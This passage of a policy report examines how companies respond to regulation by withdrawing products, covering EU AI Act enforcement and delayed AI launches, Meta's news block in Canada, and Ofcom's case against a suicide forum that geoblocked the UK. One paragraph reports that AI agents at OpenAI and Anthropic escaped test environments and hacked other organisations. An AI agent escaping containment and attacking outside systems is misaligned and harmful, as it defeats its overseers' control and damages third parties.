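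Caution probably explains most of the cases in the dataset, but the critics have a better argument for particular products. Meta AI reached Europe in March 2025, about two months before Meta began training on Europeans' posts, so the "second-rate" version was evidently good enough to release. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that Meta planned to bring its multimodal Llama to the UK despite its similar law, so the text of the GDPR alone can't have been the obstacle.

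Companies and commentators can also blame the wrong law for a product's absence. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reviewed doubts that the AI Act had kept ChatGPT's new voice mode out of the EU. OpenAI soon launched it there anyway. In January 2025, a commentary in Fortune (2025) presented Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as the latest product kept out of the EU by European rules. Sora was also unavailable in the UK, which has no AI Act.

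It is hard to estimate how much these delays harm safety. Consumer and privacy groups told TechRepublic that safety should come before speed, and a product that arrives later with better data controls supports their view. But some of the delayed products were meant to protect people. When Meta introduced facial recognition to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces, it left Europe out at first. Its vice president for content policy said that European regulation can slow the launch of "safety and integrity tools", Taylor Wessing reported.

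There is also little evidence that Europeans moved to less-governed services. Most delays affected one model among many, and Europeans could keep using an older model from the same company or a current one from a rival.

### Threats to leave

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act, then a draft, but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. He was worried that the law might classify ChatGPT as a high-risk system. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, compared such talk to blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

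The threat was never very believable. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had finished meeting the Garante's conditions for returning to Italy, and a company that works that hard to operate in one member state is unlikely to leave all 27. The threat also had no clear effect. The final Act doesn't treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but committees of the European Parliament had already voted for separate rules for such models about two weeks before Altman spoke, and those rules were kept in the final law.

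Meta relied on public campaigning. In 2024 it and other companies signed an open letter asking the EU for more consistent rules. Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute said in GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* that the letter was too vague to show where the laws conflicted. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign it.

The EU has since softened some of its rules. It postponed the AI Act's duties for major categories of high-risk system, such as those in education and biometrics, to December 2027 and August 2028. When Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* described GovAI's results, the European Parliament was considering a proposal to make data rules more workable for AI. Withheld products may have contributed to this change, along with a lot of ordinary lobbying and worry about Europe's economy. But if the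 companies were bargaining, the EU's first concession was on a law that had barely affected their launches. The postponed duties had not yet applied to anyone, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed a release.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It acts through its AI Office and can take progressively stronger measures.

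1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access through an API or to the source code.
3. It can request measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, these range from complying with the Act and reducing a serious risk to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

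A developer that refuses the request in the third step can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but the text of the law on ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lists those refusals under the same 3%. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

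The fine depends on global sales, so it can be large compared with the European market. Siegmann and Anderljung's lowest estimate of the EU's share of the world AI market is 15%. If a company made that share of its sales in the EU, the maximum fine would equal a fifth of its annual European sales, which could easily be more than its annual profit there.

The power to have a model withdrawn is less of a threat to a company that is already willing to stay out of the EU. The fines might even encourage companies to withhold models, because the Commission can fine a company for what it does in the EU once it has launched a model there. A company that never launches has a much lower risk of being fined, although Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to some models that were never released publicly.

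The Commission has one clear advantage over the Garante because it enforces these rules itself for the whole EU, so a company can't move the case to another national authority by opening an office in Dublin. Its main weakness is a lack of staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. A company with US government support can resist a rule without leaving the EU market.

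So far the European Commission has mostly talked to the companies. It calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta is the notable exception among the large Western developers. Christoph expects companies outside the code to face more requests for information.

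In the first known use of the new powers, the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. A geoblock on the finished product would not have prevented the incidents, because an agent that escapes in California can attack a server in Europe even if Europeans cannot subscribe to it.

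No clear case has emerged of a company withholding a public model from the EU because of the new powers, though four months is a short time. Bertuzzi thought some of the most advanced models might arrive a few weeks later than elsewhere while companies finished their compliance work. That delay would be much shorter than the 18 months Europeans waited for Meta AI.

Restricted models are a separate problem because even the EU authorities have had to wait for access to them. OpenAI gave the Commission access to one such model while the Commission was still asking Anthropic for Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the eventual delay at three months. A regulator that can't examine a model is poorly placed to judge its risks, even if the model is not on sale in Europe.

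The Act's first year may also have looked painless because the companies did not fully comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties for general-purpose models began, and Google followed with Gemini 3 in November. The advocacy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that neither had published a meaningful summary of its training data, which the Act requires. Both had described the data only very briefly in the documents accompanying the models. A company that can launch without meeting an awkward duty has no need to withhold the product, so the period since August 2026 is a better test of whether the Act leads companies to withhold models.

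### Whether European rules still travel

The Brussels effect that Bradford described often occurred with privacy rules. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that many multinational firms adopted GDPR-style standards everywhere.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same effect among AI developers by tracking changes in their privacy policies. Developers still use the GDPR's vocabulary, even where the GDPR may not bind them, but their policies showed almost no influence from the AI Act. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act explicitly, and only in a supplementary document. The paper borrows the phrase "Brussels Mirage" from a legal commentary to describe the idea that the Act's global influence may prove to be an illusion.

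Both parts of this result are weaker than they appear. Privacy policies are likely to use the GDPR's terms but unlikely to cover the AI Act's rules on risk assessment, so the Act could have influenced the developers without appearing there. A company can also copy the GDPR's wording without extending the rights it grants, as OpenAI did after the Italian order. The study predates the Commission's enforcement powers.

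Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. This suggests the Act has some influence on companies it doesn't bind, and Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) argues that it could become a default benchmark for transparency and risk management in this way. But the figure covers only companies that mention the Act, and mentioning a law in a report takes little effort. Changes to products would be more convincing evidence.

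Governments have shown less interest than companies. CEPA found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the EU's, and that Peru had passed two similar laws.

Whether an EU rule changes products outside Europe probably depends on which part of the product it affects. Companies can easily show an objection form, a consent window or an age check only to Europeans, and they have mostly done so. The duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images began to apply in August 2026. Companies can switch these marks on by region, but may find it easier to apply them everywhere.

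Risk assessment is harder to confine to one region. A developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so if it tests the model for dangerous capabilities and fixes what it finds in order to sell in Europe, Americans get the safer model too. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a Brussels effect for this kind of requirement, which is also the most relevant to catastrophic risk. The effect occurs only if the developer wants to sell that model in the EU. A developer that excludes Europe, as Meta did in Llama 4's licence, can release the model everywhere else with whatever testing it considers sufficient.

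## Meta's removal of news in Canada

Since August 2023, Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada because a new law would have made it pay publishers. This is a feature block, since Canadians can still use everything else on the two platforms. It has lasted more than three years, long enough to see what each side has gained from it.

### Who has to pay whom

The Government of Canada's *Online News Act* (2023) applies to search engines, social networks and similar platforms that make news available to people in Canada. A platform does this if it reproduces any part of a news item or helps people reach it "by any means", including an index or a ranking, so links count. The Act covers only platforms with much more bargaining power than news businesses, which in practice means Google and Meta.

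These two companies have to negotiate payments with Canadian news businesses. The process can go on to mediation and then to an arbitration panel, whose decision counts as an agreement. A platform can avoid this process by making its own deals first. The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), must then exempt it for up to five years if the deals meet criteria such as providing fair compensation and benefiting a significant portion of independent local and Indigenous outlets.

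The law's definition excludes platforms that carry no news, so a platform can avoid paying by removing news.

### Google paid and Meta left

Meta and Google both threatened to remove news. Google's president of global affairs vowed to remove Canadian news links from its search engine and two other products, according to The Week's *Meta's Canadian news blockade is about more than just money*. Google then agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year and received an exemption, which gave it a fixed bill instead of an unpredictable series of arbitrations. Publishers gained less than that amount because Google also ended its existing commercial deals with some of them, as Menzies points out in *News too tough to print*.

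Meta carried out its threat, and the block was complete by 9 August 2023. It covers both Canadian and foreign news for users in Canada, but people abroad can still see the Canadian outlets' pages.

In early December 2026, Meta was still blocking news in Canada, and Google was still making payments through the Canadian Journalism Collective. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) describes a Politico report that Meta and the government had nearly agreed on a deal in August, before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed. In return for an exemption, Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and funded two jobs at the Collective. The Politico report relies on one unnamed official, and the culture minister, Marc Miller, won't discuss the talks.

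The blogger howardalaw, a harsh critic of Meta, expects the commercial deals to cover the use of articles in Meta's AI products (*Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, 2026). Meta would choose the publishers and largely set the price. A few hand-picked deals seem unlikely to meet the Act's criteria, although the CRTC can grant a company an interim exemption of up to a year while it works towards meeting them.

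Meta's policy director in Canada told Politico that a trade agreement would "very likely" settle the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, took this as a pressure tactic and noted that Canada had already rescinded its digital services tax in 2025. The union Unifor, in *Standing up for the Online News Act and rejecting a break for Meta* (2026), asked the minister to reject any deal worth less than Google's. If Meta gets an exemption for less, Google will presumably want the same when its deal expires in 2029.

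Despite the block, Meta could owe payments if the CRTC decided that the company still makes news available. By late November the CRTC had spent 290 days on a legal challenge to the block. howardalaw complains that Meta bans established outlets while letting minor ones post news agency stories every day.

### What happened to the publishers

Most of the evidence comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a collaboration between McGill University and the University of Toronto. It isn't neutral. The government's heritage department, which is responsible for the Act, provides some of its funding, and according to Menzies one of the observatory's leaders backed the bill.

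*When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared Facebook activity before and after the block, using data from June to December 2023. *Old News, New Reality* (Media Ecosystem Observatory, 2024) compared the same few weeks in early summer 2023 and 2024 across five platforms. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the six months before the block with the six months after, and grouped outlets by the size of their town. Engagement here means likes, comments and shares.

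| Measure | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with national outlets on Facebook | −64% | Parker and colleagues |
| Engagement with local outlets on Facebook | −85% | Parker and colleagues |
| Number of Facebook posts by local outlets | −53% | Parker and colleagues |
| Engagement with all outlets on five platforms, after a year | −43% | Media Ecosystem Observatory |
| Engagement with outlets in large cities, all platforms | −48% | Lavigne and colleagues |
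| Engagement with outlets in rural areas, all platforms | −89% | Lavigne and colleagues |

None of these studies compared Canadian outlets with similar outlets in another country, and Facebook was already showing people less news before the block. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) dates the start of this policy to February 2021 and finds that reactions to news eventually fell by about 78%. Several owners of Canadian local papers also had financial trouble in the months around the block. But almost half of the local outlets stopped posting on Facebook by the end of September 2023, which is too sudden for a gradual decline to explain.

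Local outlets lost more than national ones because they had fewer alternatives. A national broadcaster has readers abroad, who could still see its page, and staff to make videos for TikTok. Many local papers used no social media except Facebook. Of the 713 local outlets that were active on social media in June 2023, 212 had stopped posting on every platform a year later. They had lost one of their main ways to reach readers, though they had not necessarily closed. The removal directly harmed safety in August 2023, when wildfires were burning in northern Canada and local newsrooms could not use Facebook to pass on safety orders. Government accounts stayed visible, but Parker and colleagues say these did not reach small communities well enough.

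### What happened to the users

Facebook's users hardly changed their behaviour after the block. Parker and colleagues followed 589 political and local groups that had often shared news, and found no change in the number of posts or in the reactions to them. In a smaller sample of 60 groups, the number of different people posting stayed about the same. The Star's *When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024) reports that a Meta spokesperson welcomed the research as confirmation that people come to the platforms "even without news". In July 2024, only 22% of Canadians knew about the block.

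Researchers disagree about whether people went to news sites instead. The Observatory found no sign that they had switched to news on other social platforms, and concluded that Canadians were seeing less news. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* pointed out that the Observatory had no data on visits to news sites. The Audit's *The Online News Act Disaster That Wasn't* found that visits to six large news sites had risen by an average of 31.6% since June 2023, based on estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. The changes ranged from a 15% fall at CTV to a 92% rise at the Globe and Mail, so the block can't be the only cause. The figures also don't cover local papers.

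In a later survey by Lavigne and colleagues, 45% of Facebook and Instagram users who knew about the block said they had started visiting news websites, and 36% said they now used a news app. Only 41% of Facebook users knew about the block, so the 45% amounts to fewer than a fifth of all Facebook users, and those who knew were probably the keenest news readers. Some readers seem to have moved to news sites, most likely those of the large outlets.

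Others got around the block by altering web addresses slightly and telling readers how to repair them, or by posting screenshots of articles. In the groups that Parker and colleagues sampled, news screenshots rose from about 19 to 68 a week, while posts with news links fell by about 192. The extra screenshots replaced roughly a quarter of the lost links, yet in the political groups they drew as many reactions as the links had. Readers could still argue about the news, but publishers got no visitors or revenue from the screenshots.

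The findings on unreliable sources seem to conflict. Parker and colleagues checked links in 244 political groups against a list of known misinformation sites, and the share that matched fell from 2.8% to 1.4%. In an analysis for Reuters, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that unreliable sources' share of engagement rose from 2.2% to 6.9% in the 90 days after the block.

Both findings can be right. If NewsGuard's figures are shares of engagement with all the news sources it rates, a 70% drop for reliable sources, about what the Observatory measured, would produce the whole increase in the unreliable sources' share, even if engagement with them did not grow. The mix of sources on Facebook probably got worse, but there is no good evidence that Canadians saw more misinformation in absolute terms.

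What has replaced the news is less clear. In the 2026 survey, people said they saw AI-generated posts and posts from strangers almost as often as posts from traditional media. There is no matching survey from before the block, so the block may not be the cause. Lavigne and colleagues also found that political influencers made claims without attribution in 76% of cases, compared with 31% for news organisations, but they studied YouTube and TikTok, where Meta's block doesn't apply.

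### Australia and Spain

Facebook first blocked news in Australia in February 2021, when parliament was about to pass a similar law. The block lasted about a week. It also removed the pages of health departments and the weather service during the pandemic, and snurb.info describes considerable public condemnation. The government amended the bill so that the minister had to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. Facebook then restored news and signed deals to pay publishers.

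Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew the deals. That December the Australian government proposed a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers. The charge would apply whether or not a platform carried news, so a company could not avoid it by removing news.

Spain took much longer to change its 2014 law, which required news aggregators to pay for short extracts and did not let publishers waive the fee. Google closed Google News there in December 2014 and reopened it in June 2022, after Spain had changed the law to let publishers negotiate for themselves. Google wanted this change, but the closure may not have caused it, because Spain made it while putting an EU copyright directive into effect.

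### When leaving is a strong move

Meta could keep blocking news because it lost little by doing so. Its users stayed, and it had already been demoting news for two years. In terms of the comply-or-leave formula, it kept nearly all its Canadian profit after removing the feature. Google had more to lose, since people quickly notice when a search engine can't find recent news such as election results. A 2023 white paper cited by GZERO Media estimated that linking to news earned Google $21 billion and Meta $4 billion. The paper argued that the platforms owed publishers money, so its totals may be too high, but the difference between the two companies is consistent with what they did in Canada.

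The lack of alternatives also helped Meta. Engagement with Canadian news on TikTok, YouTube and X rose by a total of 600,000 a month, only about 7% of what publishers had lost on Facebook and Instagram. Publishers therefore still needed Meta, and no rival was using news to win over Meta's users.

How long each dispute lasted probably depended partly on how many people noticed the loss. Australians noticed at once, which put pressure on both Facebook and the government, and the two sides settled within days. Most Canadians never noticed, so waiting did little political damage to Meta or the Canadian government, and publishers suffered most of the harm.

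California was considering a similar bill, and Meta threatened to block news there as well. Paying in Canada would have set a price that other governments could demand, so Meta had reason to refuse even payments it could easily afford. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, did not expect the US to rush to copy Canada, although he attributed this to a divided Congress and a coming election.

So far the block has saved Meta from paying, but it hasn't changed the law. If the law changes now, American trade pressure may be a bigger reason than the block.

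### Why an AI company would usually be in a weaker position

News was a minor feature of Facebook, but the model is the main product of a company like OpenAI. If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Canada, it would lose its Canadian subscribers, many of whom could quickly switch to a rival chatbot. This is one reason threats by AI companies to leave the EU have been hard to believe.

Meta's position in Canada is closer to that of a company that adds AI to a large existing business. Google, for example, could switch off AI summaries in one country and still sell advertising on its search engine there.

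Canada's law was meant to get money for journalism, and Meta's removal of news left publishers without that money or the readers they had reached through Meta. But if a safety law requires a company to make a dangerous function safe and the company removes the function instead, the regulator still gets much of what it wanted, as long as users don't find a worse version elsewhere.

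## What Ofcom can do once a service has blocked the United Kingdom

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, accepts that a website may block the country instead of making itself safer. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers pornography sites, search engines and "user-to-user" services, where people see what others post. These services must protect people in the UK from illegal content and keep the most harmful legal material away from children. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

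### Blocking as a permitted answer

The Act applies to a foreign service that has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK market. It also applies to a user-to-user or search service that people in the UK can use and that poses a material risk of significant harm to them, so a small American forum can fall under the Act with only a few British members.

A service owes these duties only to users in the UK. Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) concludes that a service may use a geoblock instead of safety measures. Ofcom's conditions are that the service must maintain the block consistently and must not encourage UK users to get around it, for example by linking to a VPN.

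Blocking the UK doesn't formally exempt a service. Ofcom says it prioritises cases where its action would make people in the UK safer, and it expects little further improvement from pursuing a service whose block works. It can return to the case if the block fails. A service doesn't breach either condition when people find a VPN on their own, so Ofcom tolerates some circumvention.

### Which services improved and which left

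In March 2025 Ofcom began checking what file-sharing services were doing about child sexual abuse imagery. Ofcom (2025) reported that by October two of them, 1Fichier and Gofile, had adopted perceptual hash matching. This turns each picture or video into a short code that barely changes when someone resizes the file, then compares that code with the codes of known abuse images. Ofcom took no further action against either company. Four other services blocked UK users, and Ofcom closed those cases as well, though it still checks that the blocks are in place.

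*UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running record of enforcement by the law firm Reed Smith, adds several more outcomes.

| Service | Ofcom's concern | What the service did | What Ofcom did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Fichier, Gofile | Child abuse imagery | Adopted hash matching | Took no further action |
| Four other file-sharing services | Child abuse imagery | Blocked the UK | Closed the cases |
| Transfer.it | Child abuse imagery | Adopted hash matching | Took no further action |
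| First Time Videos | No effective age checks | Paid its fine and blocked the UK | Fined it £80,000, then closed the case |
| Xgroovy | No effective age checks; unanswered information request | Added age checks, then blocked the UK | Fined it £730,000 |

When Ofcom (2026) announced the fine in September, it credited Xgroovy in the headline with introducing age checks. Reed Smith records that the site still went on to block UK addresses. The provider had already paid to set up the checks, so it may have left because visitors turned away when they saw them.

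Services have also responded differently to Ofcom's measures on intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's codes have recommended that certain higher-risk services use hash matching. By late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 services that it considered high-risk, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were installing StopNCII, a hash-matching system, and several had blocked the UK, but Ofcom didn't say how many had done each. It also opened investigations into two adult services. Some AI image and companion services have blocked UK users too.

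Ofcom may close a case against a file-sharing service after the service starts detecting abuse images when someone uploads them, or after it blocks the UK. Because a file-sharing link works in any country, detection probably removes the images for everyone, while a UK block leaves them online for the rest of the world.

A block also protects viewers but not the people shown in intimate images. Suppose a man posts such images of a former partner who lives in Leeds, and the site then blocks the UK. Her neighbours are less likely to come across the images, but people abroad can still see them. She now needs a VPN to check whether the images are still up, and perhaps to report them.

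Ofcom has little information about where users go after a block. It learned of one destination when two file-sharing services under investigation redirected their users to a third, Pixeldrain. Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* reports that Pixeldrain had not taken appropriate measures against abuse imagery at first, but adopted hash matching after Ofcom contacted it. Ofcom could follow these users because the services redirected them openly, but it is much harder to follow users who find a substitute through a search engine. In research that Reed Smith summarises, Ofcom found that 20.3% of searches for pornography returned links to sites with no apparent age checks or UK block. The test used developers' interfaces to search and AI tools, so the results may differ from what ordinary users see.

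### The suicide forum, April 2025 to July 2026

Ofcom's first investigation under the Act concerned an online suicide forum and its American provider, neither of which Ofcom names. Ofcom found that the forum had consistently carried content that intentionally encouraged or assisted suicide, which is a crime in the UK. It cites reports that link the forum to more than 130 deaths in the UK, and credits the figure to the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity. The foundation has since put the number at 164 or more.

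Ofcom opened the case on 9 April 2025, three weeks after the relevant duties took effect. The provider repeatedly told Ofcom that UK rules didn't apply to it because it was in the United States, but on 1 July it blocked UK IP addresses from both of the forum's web addresses, which showed the same content. The page UK visitors then saw promoted ways around the block, and the provider removed this advice after Ofcom raised it.

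In October Ofcom said the block had made people in the UK less likely to see illegal content. It kept the investigation open but gave it lower priority while it monitored the block. The Molly Rose Foundation and bereaved families understood this as a decision not to act.

On 4 November Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, gave Ofcom evidence that people in the UK could open a third copy of the forum, under another domain name, without a VPN. Ofcom confirmed this and contacted the provider, and the copy went offline. Ofcom had been monitoring the block for four months when the charity found this gap. A regulator can easily check whether known addresses refuse UK visitors, but a provider can register a new domain name in minutes. The regulator also has to watch for false claims of blocking, such as those of crypto exchanges that kept serving countries they said they had blocked.

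Ofcom made the case a priority again and provisionally found the provider in breach on 27 February 2026. On 13 May it fined the provider £950,000 and said it was preparing to apply for a court order (Ofcom, 2026). Antoniou, of the University of Essex, notes that the fine extended Ofcom's enforcement beyond pornography and age checks to illegal content about suicide.

By May the third copy had been offline for six months, but another gap in the block still let people in the UK who had registered with the forum log in without a VPN. Ofcom's case record, *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), explains that the Act still applied to the forum because people in the UK could use it.

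Ofcom ordered the provider to assess the risk of illegal content, moderate it, and set up proper systems for reports and complaints, all by 28 May. The provider closed the login route instead. On 20 July Ofcom (2026) said that this closure was the most it could achieve under the Act and that it had no legal options left. It did not report that the provider had carried out any of the safety measures.

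### Why a working block ruled out a court order

Ofcom had been threatening to seek business disruption measures. These are court orders that can require payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block access to it in the UK. Such an order can work against a foreign website that ignores fines, because the companies that have to carry it out do business in the UK.

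To get a court order, Ofcom has to show that the service is still breaching its duties. A serious risk to people in the UK isn't enough. Ofcom acknowledged in July that people with VPNs could still reach the forum, and that a very small number of registered users could get in without one, for technical reasons that didn't seem to be the provider's doing. But Ofcom couldn't identify anything more the provider should do that would materially reduce UK access without also affecting users in other countries. Deleting the illegal content, for example, would have protected VPN users too, but it would have changed the forum for everyone, and the Act doesn't regulate how people elsewhere use a service.

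Bereaved families had argued for a broader reading in a November 2025 letter, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom’s investigation into the suicide forum* (2025). They pointed out that the Act covers a service that is "capable of being used" in the UK and poses a material risk of significant harm. They said both conditions were still true despite the block.

Read literally, those words support the families' position, since anyone with a VPN can use the forum from the UK. But on that reading a high-risk service could never leave the UK, because no IP block stops VPNs. Ofcom's reading lets a service leave, but it means giving up on protecting people who get around the block. Ofcom never applied for an order, so no judge in this case chose between the two readings.

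Ofcom also considered asking a court for a conditional order, granted in advance, that would take effect automatically if the forum removed its block, but the Act contains no mechanism for this. The forum therefore keeps control of the block, and Ofcom can only promise "rapid action" if the forum removes it. After Samaritans reported the third copy, Ofcom took just over six months to reach a final decision. Ofcom would presumably be faster a second time, but the provider could also restore the block before a court heard the case.

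Criminal prosecution was not an option either. The Act makes only a few kinds of failure criminal, and Ofcom said the forum's failures were not among them. The Act also prohibits prosecution once Ofcom has imposed a fine.

A court order would not have made the block much tighter, because an internet provider can't tell which site a VPN user is visiting. It sees an encrypted connection to the VPN's server. The order's main advantage would have been permanence, since the forum's owner could not have switched off the block.

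The threat of an order was still useful. The provider removed its advice on avoiding the block, took down the third copy and closed the login route, each time after Ofcom intervened. But the threat could only make the provider improve the block. Once the block was good enough, Ofcom could not demand anything about the forum itself.

### Why the fine stayed unpaid

The provider had until 12 June to pay the £950,000, but Ofcom had received nothing by 20 July. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can ask a court to confirm the debt and send bailiffs to seize and sell property. If the company has none there, Ofcom has to find assets abroad, identify someone on whom it can serve legal papers, and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Ofcom says in *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) that some providers have deliberately made this harder, for instance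 by incorporating in places where company registers require little information.

Ofcom says it has started trying to recover fines from the forum's provider and every other company that has missed a deadline. It will probably struggle to collect them in the United States, where courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines. Ofcom also can't ask a British court to block a site just because its owner hasn't paid. A provider with a working geoblock and no British assets can therefore ignore a fine without losing anything in the UK.

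In the comply-or-leave formula, P is the penalty the provider expects to face after leaving, so the chance of collection matters as much as the size of the fine. If the provider thought Ofcom had a 5% chance of collecting £950,000, the fine would affect its decision as much as a £47,500 fine it was sure to pay. Raising the maximum fine would do little about the low chance of collection.

Between April 2025 and June 2026 Ofcom fined nine companies that were outside the UK or didn't state where they were. The fines totalled £6.1 million before daily penalties, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Ofcom refused to say how much it had collected, because the law restricts what it can disclose about particular businesses. At least one fined company, First Time Videos, did pay.

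### The American objection

The best-known refusal to pay comes from 4chan, an American message board. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for ignoring two requests for information. Further fines followed, and Statement's *Ofcom Seeks to Enforce 4chan Fine in the US* put the total at $700,000 in July 2026.

4chan argues that Ofcom has no authority over an American company and that the fines violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. According to the law firm Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom’s first enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom replied that the First Amendment binds the US government and not foreign regulators. This may be enough to justify imposing the fines under British law, but it helps Ofcom much less in collecting them, because the First Amendment does bind any American court that Ofcom asks for help.

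Ofcom's policy on geoblocks also helps it answer critics, since an American company that objects to the Act can block the UK and stop worrying about it. Critics can reply that a company with no staff or property in Britain shouldn't have to do even that, and that a country that dislikes a foreign website should block it at its own expense. Geoblocks are cheap, so the practical burden is small for most sites. The disagreement is mainly about whether merely being reachable from a country should create any duty.

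The lawyer Graham Smith notes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that American politicians increasingly see British and European online safety laws as overreach. A 2010 federal law already stops American courts from enforcing many foreign libel judgments that conflict with the First Amendment. Proposed shield laws would give similar protection against orders from foreign regulators. One of these, the GRANITE Act, would also let Americans sue foreign governments that try to enforce such orders against them.

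A shield law would make British fines even harder to collect, but it could not stop a British court from ordering British internet providers to block a site. 4chan could still face such an order if it stayed open to UK users and kept breaching its duties, while the suicide forum can't as long as its own block on UK users works. A company that objects to the Act on principle therefore has a practical reason to block UK users rather than stay open to them and defy Ofcom.

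The dispute also encourages companies to treat the UK as a separate market. In *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act*, the law firm RPC advises global services to build UK-specific controls instead of assuming that one worldwide standard will satisfy Ofcom. Companies that follow this advice may protect British users better, but they will have less reason to extend the same protection to users elsewhere.

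### Are people in the UK safer?

Ofcom says that the "vast majority" of UK users who don't use a VPN can no longer reach the suicide forum as a direct result of its enforcement. Major search engines have also removed links to the forum. In July Ofcom wrote to internet providers to confirm that its net neutrality guidance, which concerns equal treatment of internet traffic, doesn't prevent their content filters from blocking suicide material.

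Ofcom's announcement included no figures for how many people in the UK used the forum before the block or how many still do. Ofcom's claim is plausible for people who would have come across the forum by chance, since few of them will install a VPN to read a site they have never seen. Even a block that determined users can avoid might save lives. Suicide prevention research has long found that obstacles and delays help, because many crises pass. But most of that research concerns physical access to dangerous means, so it is only indirect evidence about blocking a website.

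The bereaved families thought Ofcom had accepted a technical fix that left the danger in place. They wrote in November 2025 that UK users were still posting on the forum and that other families had contacted the Molly Rose Foundation about suspected deaths since the block began. They also said the forum had previously used a voluntary block in Australia to make regulators lose interest, and that Ofcom's staff had not known this. They pointed out that nothing would stop the owners from lifting the UK block as soon as the investigation closed.

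The foundation's chief executive, Andy Burrows, welcomed the May fine but said that more people had died while the investigation dragged on. The foundation's account, *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000 after campaign by survivors*, also includes the families' demands for criminal sanctions and a public inquiry. Campaigners condemned the July decision, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits*. Two days later, Adele Walton, whose sister died after visiting the forum, repeated the call for an inquiry in *The Online Safety Act is supposed to make Britain's internet a safe space* (2026).

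The deaths that families reported in November are a strong reason for a regulator to test a block thoroughly, including with existing accounts and other domain names, before it relaxes. The deaths don't show how well the repaired block works, because at that time people could open the third copy of the forum without a VPN, and the login gap was still there the following May. Ofcom lowered the priority of the case in October and reversed that decision within weeks because of outside evidence.

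The families were also right to worry that the block might be lifted. Ofcom responded in its July announcement by promising to keep monitoring the site, but its earlier monitoring had missed an unblocked copy. People outside the UK have gained nothing from the case, since the forum still operates everywhere else.

### What might change

In July Ofcom said it was working with the government on whether to strengthen business disruption measures, but by early November the government had not changed them. Smith described the many ideas for amending the Act as proposals, several of them from evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. Smith also quoted Ofcom telling the inquiry that it had not yet published its review. The Act now includes powers to bring AI services into scope over illegal AI-generated content, but these don't affect what Ofcom can do after a service has blocked the UK.

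The forum case suggests two changes. Parliament could allow conditional orders, which would require internet providers to block a site as soon as the site's own block failed. It could also make an unpaid fine a ground for blocking. The first change would address the families' worry about whether the block would last. The second would mainly affect companies that hope to return to the UK.

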